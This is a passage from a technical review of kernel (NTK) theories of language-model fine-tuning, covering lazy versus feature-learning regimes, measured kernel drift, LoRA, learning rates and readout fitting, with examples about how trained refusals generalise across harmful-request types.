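They first tested whether kernel regression, using only the pretrained kernel, could do the tasks. It reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance on 12 of the 14. This shows that the pretrained gradients contain enough information for those tasks, but not that fine-tuning uses them this way.

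The researchers put the final weights from a real fine-tuning run into the linearised model, and counted the approximation as good if it kept at least half of the improvement. They also compared the kernel before and after fine-tuning, and accepted an average relative change in its values of less than 2. By these standards, eight tasks consistently showed kernel behaviour.

The table gives accuracies for five of the tasks, with 64 examples per class and Adam as the optimiser. The last column is the share of the improvement that remained after linearisation.

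| Task | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned | Kernel regression | Linearised | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a review positive?) | 79.0% | 89.3% | 89.1% | 88.6% | 93% |
| SST-5 (the same, in five grades) | 32.6% | 48.5% | 49.1% | 42.9% | 65% |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 51.2% | 74.2% | 65.4% | 60.4% | 40% |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 48.1% | 67.9% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 35% |
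| SNLI (the same, for image captions) | 49.8% | 76.9% | 64.1% | 56.9% | 26% |

The lazy account works almost perfectly for two-class sentiment tasks, but it misses most of the improvement from fine-tuning on tasks about whether one sentence follows from another. With only 16 examples per class, the linearised model did worse on two of these, MNLI and SNLI, than the model did before fine-tuning.

### What the thresholds let through

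Malladi and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying figures, which is good advice.

The 90% threshold is a weak test when the pretrained model already does well. On a set of customer reviews, RoBERTa's accuracy was 86.2% before fine-tuning and 94.3% after plain gradient descent on 64 examples per class. Ninety per cent of 94.3% is 84.9%, so the pretrained model would have passed without fine-tuning. Kernel regression reached 93.7%, which is good evidence for this task because it nearly matches gradient descent.

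The 50% threshold allows half of the improvement to come from something other than lazy training. SST-5 passes it comfortably, although linearising the model removes a third of the improvement.

The limit on kernel change is even looser, since a kernel value of 4 could become 11 or −3 and stay within it. The average does not distinguish uniform growth, which leaves the response profile unchanged, from changes of sign, which could reverse it. On SNLI, the kernel for Adam changed by 0.62, well below the limit, but linearisation kept barely a quarter of the improvement.

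A run can also fail the test even when the task allows lazy training. On AG News, a dataset of news articles to be sorted by topic, kernel regression did nearly as well as fine-tuning, but fine-tuning with Adam was not lazy. Malladi and colleagues suggest that training with a very small learning rate could have solved the task lazily, but the rate that gave the best accuracy was larger.

### Natural tasks and the role of the prompt

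Malladi and colleagues also proved that fine-tuning should be lazy under a certain condition. Let $\chi$ be the slope of the loss with respect to the model's output, which measures the remaining error on an example. They call a task natural for a given way of pretraining if $\chi$ approaches zero on every example as the pretrained network becomes infinitely wide. Such a network could do the task from the prompt alone. Both approximations hold in the infinite-width limit for natural tasks, under technical assumptions about the architecture and learning rates.

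As with the quantity $\kappa$ of Chizat and colleagues, a small starting error means that the weights do not have to move far.

A good prompt can make a task natural by turning it into something the model was trained to do in pretraining. The alternative is to add a new output layer, whose initial errors do not vanish however wide the pretrained network is. On QQP, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, kernel regression trailed fine-tuning by 16 points with a new output layer and by 3 points with a prompt. The 16-point gap appeared even though Malladi and colleagues had fitted the new layer before fine-tuning the rest.

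The wording of the prompt matters too. On SST-2 with 16 examples per class, removing the words "It was" from the prompt, which left only a blank after the review, lowered kernel regression from 88% to 78%. Fine-tuning still reached 88%, so it could make up for a poor prompt in a way that a fixed kernel could not. The prompts for several of the failed tasks were also poor. For TREC, which asks what type of answer a question calls for, the prompt was little more than a colon.

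Little direct evidence supports the condition. Malladi and colleagues compared the average starting error of RoBERTa-base with that of RoBERTa-large, which is wider. The wider model's error was lower on four of nine tasks, higher on three and the same on two. RoBERTa-large is also deeper, so the comparison does not isolate width. Starting accuracy also did not predict which tasks a fixed kernel could solve. The pretrained model was close to chance on RTE, another task about what follows from a text, yet kernel regression came within 3 points of fine-tuning. On MNLI and SNLI, the model started well above chance, but kernel regression did poorly.

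If the condition is broadly right, whether fine-tuning is lazy can depend on which behaviour a developer trains. A model that already refuses some bomb requests needs only a small change to refuse the rest. A model that has almost never given harmful advice has an error close to 1 on every harmful example, so the theorem gives no reason to expect lazy training. Training might still be lazy, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

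### LoRA and a penalty on distance

Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the original weight matrices and adds to each a product of two small ones. One of the small matrices starts with random values and the other with zeros. The gradient for the zero matrix is then a random projection of the gradient for the full weights. Kernel values are inner products of gradients, and random projections with enough dimensions nearly preserve inner products. Malladi and colleagues used this to prove that, with plain gradient descent and a large enough rank, LoRA has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning.

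The result explains how LoRA behaves only if full fine-tuning is lazy. If it is, a trained behaviour should be about equally broad under LoRA and full fine-tuning, which a developer could test.

*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* takes a different approach. Instead of assuming that fine-tuning is lazy, it adds a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the distance from the starting weights. For plain gradient descent on squared error, the distance then satisfies

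$$\|\theta_t-\theta_0\|\le 2L\,\|f_0-y\|\,\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda},$$

where $L$ limits how fast the outputs can change as the weights move. Without the penalty, the bound grows in proportion to training time. With it, the bound levels off at $2L\|f_0-y\|/\lambda$, so the weights cannot wander arbitrarily far in a long run.

A second theorem bounds the gap between the outputs of the real model and those of its linearised version, but the bound grows over time even when the penalty is strong. The theory therefore cannot guarantee lazy behaviour late in training, although the gap itself may not grow.

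The experiments fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA and AdamW for ten epochs per run. The tasks were SST-2, whose full training set has about 67,000 examples, and CoLA, in which the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. The table gives the fine-tuned model's accuracy and the gap between the two models' outputs.

| Strength of penalty | CoLA: gap | CoLA: accuracy | SST-2: gap | SST-2: accuracy |
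|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 1.71 | 89.3% |
| 10 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 1 | 1.27 | 80.2% | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| None | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.79 | 91.6% |

A strong penalty narrowed the gap between the models but did not close it. On CoLA, a penalty of 10 reduced the gap by a quarter with almost no loss of accuracy. On SST-2, the same penalty reduced it by a sixth, but weaker penalties could widen it.

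The paper claims linearity only for fine-tuning with such a penalty, so its title is broader than its result. It also reports experiments on two small generative models, GPT-2 and OPT-125M, but these experiments only relate properties of the starting kernel to accuracy and do not test whether the fine-tuned models stay near their linearised versions.

### Kernel drift in larger generative models

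Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, measured the kernel of much larger models during fine-tuning. They wanted to pick useful training examples from a large general collection by computing kernel values once, before training. This only makes sense if the kernel does not change much during training.

They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and two other models on questions from finance, medicine, law and psychology. After each epoch they computed the cosine between the current kernel and the starting one, called kernel alignment in earlier sections. The table gives the cosines after ten epochs on financial text. The percentages, calculated from the cosines, give the size of the part of the final kernel that is not a multiple of the starting kernel.

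| Model | Cosine with LoRA | Changed part | Cosine with full fine-tuning | Changed part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.9991 | 4% | 0.9961 | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.9975 | 7% | 0.9853 | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 0.9989 | 5% | 0.9979 | 6% |
| Hermes3-8B | 0.9915 | 13% | 0.9883 | 15% |

These high values are the most direct evidence that fine-tuning a modern language model can be nearly lazy. In all four models, full fine-tuning changed the kernel more than LoRA did.

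The kernel can still change when the cosine is close to 1, because the changed part grows with the square root of the cosine's distance from 1. Wang and colleagues proved that if the cosine stays above $1-\epsilon$, training follows the fixed-kernel path, apart from changes in speed and an error at each moment. That error is at most a fraction $\sqrt{2\epsilon}/(1-\epsilon)$ of the starting kernel's size times the size of the loss gradient. For a cosine of 0.99, the fraction is 14%. The errors can add up over a long run if they all point the same way.

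The drift also depended on the data. With LoRA on legal text, the cosine for Llama was still 0.9994 after ten epochs. On medical questions, it fell steadily from 0.9991 after the first epoch to 0.9938 after the tenth. For Qwen on medical questions, the cosine fell to an average of 0.979 and varied considerably between runs.

Wang and colleagues extended some runs to 50 epochs, and the cosine stayed above 0.997 at every reported checkpoint. Fifty epochs need not be very long training when there is little data. In the paper's main experiments, each update used 256 examples from a domain set of 1,000. If the drift runs did the same, ten epochs came to about 40 steps, far fewer than Malladi and colleagues used. The learning rate also fell towards zero during each run, so smaller steps may explain why the kernel hardly moves in the last epochs.

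### What a high cosine can miss

All four models were compared on 100 inputs from the domain they had trained on. The cosine can miss a change in a single pair of prompts, as an earlier example showed, and also a change between two kinds of prompt.

Suppose that, in a set of 90 bomb requests and 10 ransomware requests, each request has a kernel value of 4 with itself, 3 with any other request of its kind and 1 with a request of the other kind. If the value between the two kinds rises to 1.6 and the others stay the same, the cosine between the old and new kernels is 0.996, about the same as for Llama after full fine-tuning. But a training step on all the bomb requests together now affects ransomware requests 0.53 times as much as bomb requests, up from 0.33. The cosine computed on the bomb requests alone would be exactly 1.

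The example shows only that such a change could go unnoticed, not that one took place in these models.

To measure the kernel, Wang and colleagues use the gradient of the sum of all tokens' scores, which avoids computing a full matrix for each pair of inputs. Their values ranked pairs of examples almost as the exact kernel did, with rank correlations between 0.957 and 0.999. But adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the sum of the scores does not determine whether a model refuses. For studying breadth, the gradient of the log-odds of refusal would be a better choice.

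### A second check that the untrained model would pass

Wang and colleagues also ran kernel regression on three of their domains, and it met the 90% threshold of Malladi and colleagues in all three. The table compares their results with the accuracy of Llama3-8B-Instruct before fine-tuning, averaged over the same tasks.

| Domain | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned | 90% of fine-tuned | Kernel regression |
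|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 72.5% | 77.3% | 69.5% | 71.6% |
| Law | 58.9% | 52.4% | 47.1% | 54.5% |
| Psychology | 78.8% | 85.1% | 76.6% | 88.4% |

The model would have passed in every domain before fine-tuning. The untuned model did slightly better than kernel regression in finance, and fine-tuning made the model worse in law. The measurements of kernel drift are therefore much better evidence of lazy training than these accuracies.

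### The assumption of a relatively stable kernel

Some theories of fine-tuning assume a stable kernel. The "relatively stable kernel assumption" in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) is that the kernel's relative structure stays about the same, even if its overall size changes. This is more useful for questions of breadth than assuming a strictly constant kernel, because uniform growth of the kernel does not affect the response profile.

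To support the assumption, they cite earlier experiments in which all the weights of base models were fine-tuned for limited periods, and they note that their own experiments fall within the same limits. The assumption is therefore better supported for short runs than for the long ones in which a behaviour might slowly broaden.

Huang and colleagues use the kernel theory to explain why further fine-tuning can undo a model's earlier safety training, and why the model then relearns safe behaviour faster than it first learned it. They observed both effects in experiments on safety training, emergent misalignment and the sentiment of replies. These results fit the theory, but they are indirect evidence about the kernel because other theories could also predict fast relearning.

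Their equations also make concrete how the softmax can shift the response profile under a fixed kernel. Consider the next token of a reply. Let $\tilde\pi^{+}$ be the distribution of that token among replies that will turn out to be refusals, and $\tilde\pi^{-}$ its distribution among all other replies. For a small change $\Delta z$ in the token scores, their formula implies that the log-odds of a refusal change by

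$$(\tilde\pi^{+}-\tilde\pi^{-})\cdot\Delta z .$$

The kernel determines $\Delta z$, but training also changes the two distributions. Suppose a model first refuses in many different ways and later almost always begins its refusals with "Sorry". Raising the score of "Sorry" on a ransomware request then has a larger effect on refusal than it had before.

### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

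The evidence so far comes from fine-tuning on fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces replies, a reward function scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) analyses this process with a kernel that may change at every step.

Let $\phi(x)$ be the features just before the output layer $W$, and $J(x)$ their derivatives with respect to the other parameters. The kernel for all the token scores then has two parts:

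$$K(x',x)=\bigl(\phi(x')\cdot\phi(x)\bigr)I+W\,J(x')\,J(x)^{\top}W^{\top}.$$

Training the output layer produces the first part, and training everything below it produces the second. Tomihari found that features of different texts pointed in rather similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. If the feature vectors are equally long, the first part alone raises a token's score on other texts by about 0.6 times as much, on average, as on the trained text. That response would be very broad without requiring new features. The second part can distinguish between texts more finely.

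Tomihari also tracked how quickly each group of parameters moved during reinforcement learning, and found that the output layer completed its movement earliest. Because $W$ appears in the second part of the kernel, this movement changes the kernel even if the features stay fixed. Training the output layer first and then the whole model sped up learning, which is what we would expect if the early change in the kernel helps.

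However, the movement was measured relative to each group's own final distance, so it shows when the output layer moved but not how far. This is evidence that reinforcement learning changes the kernel, but not that the change is large.

Reinforcement learning also differs from the fixed-kernel account in a more basic way, because the model trains on replies it generates, so the training examples change as the model changes. Even if the kernel stayed fixed, the response profile could widen or narrow as the model produced and learned from different replies.

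### How the answer depends on task, data and duration

The clearest differences are between tasks. Fine-tuning RoBERTa was nearly lazy on two-class sentiment tasks at every data size, but not on tasks that ask whether one sentence follows from another. A prompt that resembles pretraining makes fine-tuning lazier, but does not fully explain the difference between tasks.

The effect of more data also varies by task. Malladi and colleagues repeated part of their comparison with 512 examples per class. The table shows by how many percentage points fine-tuning with plain gradient descent beat kernel regression.

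| Task | 16 per class | 64 per class | 512 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 0.5 | 3.6 | 8.5 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 6.2 | 8.3 | 11.0 |
| TREC (what type of answer does a question call for?) | 24.3 | 15.4 | 9.0 |

With 32 examples in total, a fixed pretrained kernel did almost as well as fine-tuning on MRPC, but with about a thousand it did clearly worse. Fine-tuning made better use of additional data on such tasks. On TREC, the gap shrank with more data, perhaps because enough examples can make up for a nearly useless prompt.

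The effect of training duration is the least certain. Malladi and colleagues increased the number of steps in proportion to the number of examples, so their results cannot separate the effects of the two. The plain kernel changed more with 64 examples per class than with 16 on six of the eight single-sentence tasks. On sentiment in customer reviews, its average relative change rose from 0.32 to 0.66. Wang and colleagues kept the data fixed as training continued, and the kernel drifted steadily on medical questions but hardly at all on legal text.

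A developer who fine-tunes a chat model for a few dozen steps on a behaviour it already shows can therefore reasonably start by assuming that the kernel stays fixed. This assumption is a poor one for RoBERTa on MNLI or SNLI, even with little data. These measurements do not show whether it holds for a behaviour that the model almost never showed before, or for thousands of steps on a large generative model. To find out, a developer would have to track the kernel values between trained and untrained prompts during the run.

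## What decides whether fine-tuning reuses features or changes them?

In the networks that theorists can solve, the sizes of the weights at the start of fine-tuning largely determine whether a model reuses its pretrained features, refines them or ignores them. The learning rate and a few other training choices also matter. Experiments on language models support some of these findings.

Fine-tuning can be "lazy" in two ways. The model can keep its pretrained features and change only how strongly each one affects the output, or it can treat pretrained and unused features alike, as if it had never been pretrained. The tangent kernel stays nearly fixed in both cases, but the starting kernel differs between them, and so does the breadth of the trained behaviour.

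### A diagonal network with two stages of training

Anguita and colleagues pretrain a diagonal network, which has separate weights for each feature, and then fine-tune it. The overall weight on feature $d$ is

$$\beta_d=w_d^+v_d^+-w_d^-v_d^-,$$

where the $w$'s are hidden weights and the $v$'s are output weights, also called the readout. Before pretraining, all hidden weights equal some $w$ and all output weights some $v$. The absolute scale is $c=w^2+v^2$. The relative scale is $\lambda=(w^2-v^2)/c$, which runs from −1 (only the output weights are above zero) to 1 (only the hidden weights are).

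After pretraining, both hidden weights of each feature take the value $w_d^++w_d^-$, and every output weight is reset to $\gamma$. The score then starts at 0 again, but the hidden weights still carry what the network learned. If pretraining gave feature $d$ an overall weight of $b_d$, the feature enters fine-tuning with a starting scale of

$$s_d=c(1+\lambda)\left(1+\sqrt{1+(b_d/c)^2}\right)+\gamma^2 .$$

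A feature that pretraining used therefore starts out larger than one it did not use. Anguita and colleagues prove that fine-tuning in small steps reaches the solution that fits the data with the smallest total penalty $\sum_d q_d(\beta_d)$, where

$$q_d(\beta)=\frac{s_d}{2}\left(1-\sqrt{1+\frac{\beta^2}{s_d^2}}+\frac{\beta}{s_d}\operatorname{arcsinh}\frac{\beta}{s_d}\right).$$

Up to a constant factor, this is the quantity $Q_\alpha$ of Woodworth and colleagues with a separate scale for each feature. Small scales again favour sparse solutions, and large scales spread the weight over many features. When $s_d$ is large, the penalty is close to $\beta^2/4s_d$, so features with larger starting scales are penalised less.

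### Why full reuse and full sparsity exclude each other

Two measures describe the penalty. The $\ell$-order is the percentage by which the penalty rises when $\beta_d$ grows by 1%. It ranges from 1, where the preference for sparse solutions is strongest, to 2, where there is no such preference. The pretraining dependence is the percentage by which the penalty changes when $b_d$ grows by 1%. It ranges from −1, where a feature twice as strong after pretraining incurs half the penalty, to 0, where pretraining does not affect the penalty.

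A model cannot both fully reuse its features and fully prefer sparse solutions. Its two values would then be −1 and 1, which add up to 0, and Anguita and colleagues prove that the sum is always between 1 and 2. Pretraining affects the penalty only through the starting scale, $s_d$. Raising $s_d$ by 1% changes the penalty by $(1-\ell\text{-order})$%, and raising $b_d$ by 1% raises $s_d$ by at most 1%. When the $\ell$-order is 1, $s_d$ does not affect the penalty, so pretraining cannot either.

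Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, introduced both measures and found an earlier form of this trade-off for pretraining from vanishingly small weights, where the sum is exactly 1. They described an intermediate regime, "nested feature selection", in which fine-tuning relies on a small subset of the pretrained features. Anguita and colleagues extended the analysis to other starting weights and derived the test error with a method from statistical physics. The method is not fully rigorous, but its results agreed with their simulations.

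### The four regimes

| Regime | $\ell$-order | Pretraining dependence | What fine-tuning does | Works best if the new task uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, pretraining-independent | 1 | 0 | Learns a few features, whether or not pretraining used them | different features from pretraining |
| Lazy, pretraining-dependent | 2 | −1 | Reuses pretrained features almost unchanged | the same features |
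| Lazy, pretraining-independent | 2 | 0 | Spreads weight over all features alike | (not the best in any case tested) |
| Rich, pretraining-dependent | below 2 | below 0 | Selects and refines some pretrained features | a subset of the pretrained features |

Whether fine-tuning reuses features or learns them afresh depends on the relative scale of the hidden and output weights before pretraining. If the hidden weights are larger, the pretrained features end up large, and fine-tuning can fit the new task by adjusting the readout. If the output weights are larger, the hidden features stay small. Resetting the readout near zero then removes most of the network's scale, so the weights have to grow again, and the network learns features as they grow. In this model, the relative scale has no effect on the solution pretraining finds, but it strongly affects fine-tuning.

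A large absolute scale or a large readout makes every feature start out large, whether or not the network used it in pretraining. Either one pushes the network into the lazy regime where pretraining makes no difference.

The starting scales also determine breadth. With one training prompt, the weight on feature $d$ grows as $s_d\sinh(x_dz)$, which is the earlier formula with a separate scale $s_d$ for each feature. Suppose a bomb request has a feature of size 0.8 that all dangerous requests share and an explosives feature of size 1. Suppose also that pretraining gave the shared feature a weight of 1 and the explosives feature a weight of 0. A ransomware request has the shared feature but not the explosives one. The table gives the breadth over this request when $c=0.1$ and the target score is 1.

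| Relative scale and readout | Regime | Breadth at the start | Breadth at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda=1$, $\gamma=0$ | Lazy, pretraining-dependent | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| $\lambda=-0.99$, $\gamma=0$ | Rich, pretraining-dependent | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| $\lambda=-0.999999$, $\gamma=0$ | Nearly rich, pretraining-independent | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| $\lambda=0$, $\gamma=10$ | Lazy, pretraining-independent | 0.39 | 0.39 |

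Both lazy networks keep their breadth, but one is twice as broad as the other because it reuses the shared feature. The rich networks gradually rely more on the explosives feature during fine-tuning because it is stronger in the training prompt, and the behaviour narrows. If the shared feature instead has size 1 and the explosives feature has size 0.8, and pretraining learned only the explosives feature, the breadth in the third row rises from 0.22 to 0.85. Feature learning during fine-tuning weakens the influence of pretraining, and this can widen or narrow the behaviour.

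### Tests on image classifiers and a small transformer

Anguita and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 image classifier on 98 of the 100 classes in the CIFAR-100 dataset and fine-tuned it on the other two. They repeated this for fifty random choices of classes. To imitate a negative relative scale, they shrank the starting weights of all but the last stages. This improved accuracy after fine-tuning, although the individual scales did not always rank in the same order. Enlarging all the weights lowered accuracy, and shrinking the readout before fine-tuning helped at intermediate amounts of data.

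In the last hidden layer, all three changes produced the pattern expected of the rich, pretraining-dependent regime. After fine-tuning, the hidden activity varied in fewer directions, and nearly all of them were inherited from pretraining. Smaller early layers still helped with the Adam optimiser, with a 60/40 split of the classes, and with fine-tuning on photographs of house numbers.

In another experiment, a one-layer transformer was pretrained for a million steps on modular addition and multiplication with three moduli, then fine-tuned for 32,000 steps on one of nine moduli. Shrinking the starting weights of its embedding, the layer that turns input tokens into vectors, generally reduced the error. Moduli that shared no prime factor with the pretraining moduli were harder.

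These experiments support the theory's predictions about accuracy on new examples of the fine-tuning task, but they did not measure how far a behaviour spreads to other kinds of input.

### Learning rate

A developer fine-tuning an existing language model can choose the learning rate but not the weights that pretraining started from. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter language models on conversations with an assistant, using a range of learning rates. At equal training loss, higher rates led to lower scores on six tests of general ability and rotated the main directions of the models' hidden activations further from their pretrained positions.

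They explain this by what happens within a single step. As a step gets longer, the features rotate roughly in proportion to its length, but each further increase in length lowers the loss by less. For example, if a step of length $a$ rotates the features by $a$ and lowers the loss by $a-a^2/2$, then a step of 0.1 rotates them by 1.05 per unit of loss reduction, and a step of 1 rotates them by 2. In one of the models, OLMo 1, most of the difference between learning rates arose early in training.

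Rofin and colleagues found the same pattern in a diagonal network with 100 features. Large steps erased pretrained features that the new task did not need, while small steps fitted the data without erasing them. The amount of change also depended on the sharpness of the loss, meaning its largest curvature. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of pretraining leaves a model in a sharper region, so the same fine-tuning learning rate is closer to instability and changes features more. They use this to explain why very long pretraining can make a model forget more during fine-tuning.

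Jiang and colleagues found that larger learning rates gave a final kernel more closely aligned with the training targets. Sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2 divided by the learning rate, then oscillates around that value, a state known as the edge of stability. In a small vision transformer, the alignment rose in steps, each following a fall in sharpness.

Their two-layer linear network suggests why. Write $X$ for the matrix of training inputs. After an early phase, the network's outputs are $a v$, where $a$ is the size of the output layer and $v$ has one entry per training example, and the kernel is $a^2X^{\top}X+vv^{\top}$. Once the outputs match the targets $y$, $v$ equals $y/a$, and the kernel becomes

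$$K=a^2X^{\top}X+\frac{1}{a^2}\,yy^{\top}.$$

The first part compares examples by their inputs, and the second compares them only by their targets. If the first part causes the instability, a high learning rate forces $a$ to decrease and the second part grows.

This theory predicts more kernel change, but not whether the trained behaviour becomes broader. Alignment with the targets concerns the training prompts and does not determine what the model does on other prompts. In the diagonal network, larger steps strengthen the features that best fit the fine-tuning data, and those features may or may not occur in untrained prompts. Rofin and colleagues measured forgetting, which is a change on untrained inputs, but a model can get worse at arithmetic without showing the trained behaviour on arithmetic prompts.

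The evidence on kernel change in language models is also mixed. When Wang and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0.0002 to 0.002, the cosine similarity between the kernel and its starting value still stayed close to 1. At 0.02, training diverged. These results are compatible with those of Rofin and colleagues, because the cosine covers inputs from the training domain and can miss changes on other inputs.

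### Starting from a fitted readout

When developers add a new output layer, or readout, to a pretrained model, they can train it alone before training the whole network. The size of the readout affects how far the features must then move. In the kernel regime, a training step moves the features in proportion to the readout's size and changes the output in proportion to the square of that size. If the readout is 25 times as large, the features need to move about 1/25 as far to produce the same change in output. Training the readout first also leaves smaller errors for the rest of the network to correct.

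*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) measured how much fine-tuning changes the features of RoBERTa-base, using 13 text-classification datasets. On RTE, where the model judges whether a text implies a given statement, fitting the readout before fine-tuning increased its size from 0.8 to 31. Fine-tuning with LoRA then moved the features by 4.6 units, compared with 10.6 when the readout was not fitted first. Artificially enlarging the readout also reduced feature movement in almost every case.

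This method may not preserve breadth, because fitting the readout changes the kernel before full fine-tuning begins. As in Tomihari's analysis of reinforcement learning, one part of the kernel comes from training the readout and a finer part from training the features. On CommitmentBank, another dataset about what follows from a text, the features of different texts were nearly parallel, with an average cosine of 0.997, so the readout's part spreads any change to almost every text. Fitting the readout first raised the finer part's share of the change in output from about 20% to nearly all of it. If features are also nearly parallel across different kinds of prompt, the theory predicts that the response will be narrower from the start and change less afterwards.

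Tomihari and Sato's theory covers a single pass through the data, and the protection may not last. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, found that fitting the readout first only delayed damage to the pretrained features. If the new task needs a feature the network lacks, the fitted readout compensates with the old features. Once full training begins, the readout and the old features both have to change. A chat model that keeps its pretrained output layer already has a fitted readout, so fitting the readout first matters mainly for models with new output layers.

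### Separate learning speeds for different layers

Boursier and Flammarion proved that a network can learn a new feature without disturbing the old ones if the output layer trains much faster than the hidden layer. The target in their model is a sum of $m+1$ hidden units. The network starts with $m$ of these units already correct and one spare unit with a tiny weight and a random direction. The output layer trains so fast that its weights are always optimal for the current hidden units.

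Under these conditions, the length of each hidden unit's weight vector stays constant and only its direction changes. The direction turns at a speed inversely proportional to the square of the length. The tiny spare unit therefore turns far faster than the pretrained ones, and in the limit it alone moves. Write $\rho(t)$ for the cosine between its direction and that of the missing feature. With high probability,

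$$\rho(t)\ge 1-e^{-k(t-Cm)}\qquad\text{for } t\ge Cm,$$

where $k$ and $C$ are constants. The wait of $Cm$ arises because the readout at first gives the new unit a weight of only about $1/m$, so the unit hardly moves.

For $d$-dimensional inputs, the number of training examples needed is of order $d$, however many features the network already has. Learning all the features from scratch would take at least order $md$ examples. The proof requires that the features are perpendicular and that $d$ is at least of order $m^2$, so that the spare unit is unlikely to start where it would settle on a wrong solution.

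In an experiment with 20 pretrained features, 500 dimensions and 4,000 examples, the two-speed method learned the new feature and left the old ones almost intact. Training all layers at the same speed also fitted the training data, but it damaged the old features and did worse on new data. The two-speed method needed many more passes through the data to reach its best result.

The theory predicts that the breadth of the behaviour changes late in training, in a direction that depends on which prompts have the new feature. While the old features compensate for the missing one, the behaviour spreads to prompts that share the old features. Once the network has learned the new feature, the behaviour shifts to prompts that have it. For example, when the training data is fixed, refusal widens late in training if all dangerous requests have the new feature, and narrows if only bomb requests have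 it.

### Penalties for leaving the starting weights, and the number of steps

A penalty on distance from the pretrained weights limits kernel change, as the experiments with LoRA showed. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* also derives how strong the penalty has to be. To keep the weights within a distance $r$ of their starting values, it is enough to set the strength to

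$$\lambda_0=\frac{2L\,\|f_0-y\|}{r},$$

where $L$ again limits how fast the outputs can change and $\|f_0-y\|$ is the starting error. A behaviour that the model almost never shows at first therefore needs a stronger penalty than one it nearly has already. Where the penalty applies matters as well. In Boursier and Flammarion's experiment, penalising only the hidden layer worked about as well as using two speeds, but penalising all parameters did much worse.

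A penalty can also change breadth under a fixed kernel, because it stops the model from fully learning slow components. With squared-error loss and a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the model learns only a fraction $\lambda_j/(\lambda_j+\lambda)$ of a component with eigenvalue $\lambda_j$. In the earlier example with English and Welsh bomb requests, a model trained with a penalty of 0.1 learns 91% of the English target but only 50% of the Welsh one. This reduces the final breadth over the Welsh ransomware request from 0.80 to 0.57. In the bath-bomb example, the same penalty leaves the behaviour broader, with a final relative change on the Python question of 0.15 instead of 0.06. The theory therefore predicts that a penalty keeps the final profile closer to the early one, which may make it wider or narrower than it would be without the penalty.

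Stopping early has a similar effect because it also leaves the slow components unlearned. If the kernel is not fixed, additional steps also give the features more time to change, though when they change most differs between models. In the two-speed model, the important change comes after a delay. In the language models of Rofin and colleagues, the features rotated quickly at first and more slowly later, so a short run avoids only part of the rotation. More steps therefore imply more kernel change, but they do not by themselves imply a wider behaviour.

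### Very strong feature learning in pretraining

Stronger feature learning in pretraining can help later fine-tuning up to a point. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) derived this in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* for wide two-layer linear networks that learn one direction in pretraining and another in fine-tuning. In their main linear model, fine-tuning freezes the features and trains only the readout.

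With unlimited pretraining data, ordinary feature learning makes the network more sensitive to the pretrained direction but still able to use all the others. In the extreme limit of feature learning, every hidden unit responds only to the pretrained direction, so a fine-tuned readout can learn only the part of the new task that lies along it. The table gives the test error from the paper's formulas when the pretrained direction and the new task's direction have a cosine of 0.8. An error of 1 means the network has learned nothing. The third column uses a feature-learning strength of 10 on the paper's scale.

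| Fine-tuning examples per input dimension | No pretraining | Strong feature learning | Extreme feature learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

More fine-tuning data cannot lower the error in the last column, because the other directions are gone. If the pretraining data are limited, the remaining direction also contains noise from the pretraining sample.

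The collapse predicts that a trained behaviour will spread very unevenly across prompts. If $v$ is the surviving direction, training on prompt $x$ gives a response on prompt $x'$ that is $(v\cdot x')/(v\cdot x)$ times the response on $x$. A behaviour trained on bomb requests would therefore spread fully to any prompt that has the surviving feature just as strongly, however different the prompt is otherwise, and would have no effect on prompts without the feature.

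Feature learning during fine-tuning can build new features while degrading the old ones somewhat. In one of Lauditi and colleagues' experiments, a nonlinear network first learned a linear function and then its square from 100 examples. Stronger feature learning on the second task sped up early progress but caused more forgetting of the first, and an intermediate strength gave the best balance. On pairs of CIFAR-10 image classes, pretraining on 10,000 images helped the network learn a second pair from 200 images at every feature-learning strength they tried.

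### What would have to hold in a language model

The four regimes, the two-speed proof and the collapse of features all come from networks with at most two layers. For the results on breadth to carry over, a language model would need weights that can strengthen a shared feature separately from a private one. In the dense linear network, the kernel can change a great deal without the shared feature being strengthened separately. Real features also overlap, and one weight in a transformer typically affects many of them.

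The two-speed result also depends on spare units starting out much smaller than the pretrained ones. Boursier and Flammarion expect pretraining to leave such units because weight decay shrinks features that a network does not use. Their proof relies on small units changing direction faster under plain gradient descent. Adam rescales each parameter's step, so the relative speeds could be quite different when a language model is fine-tuned with it.

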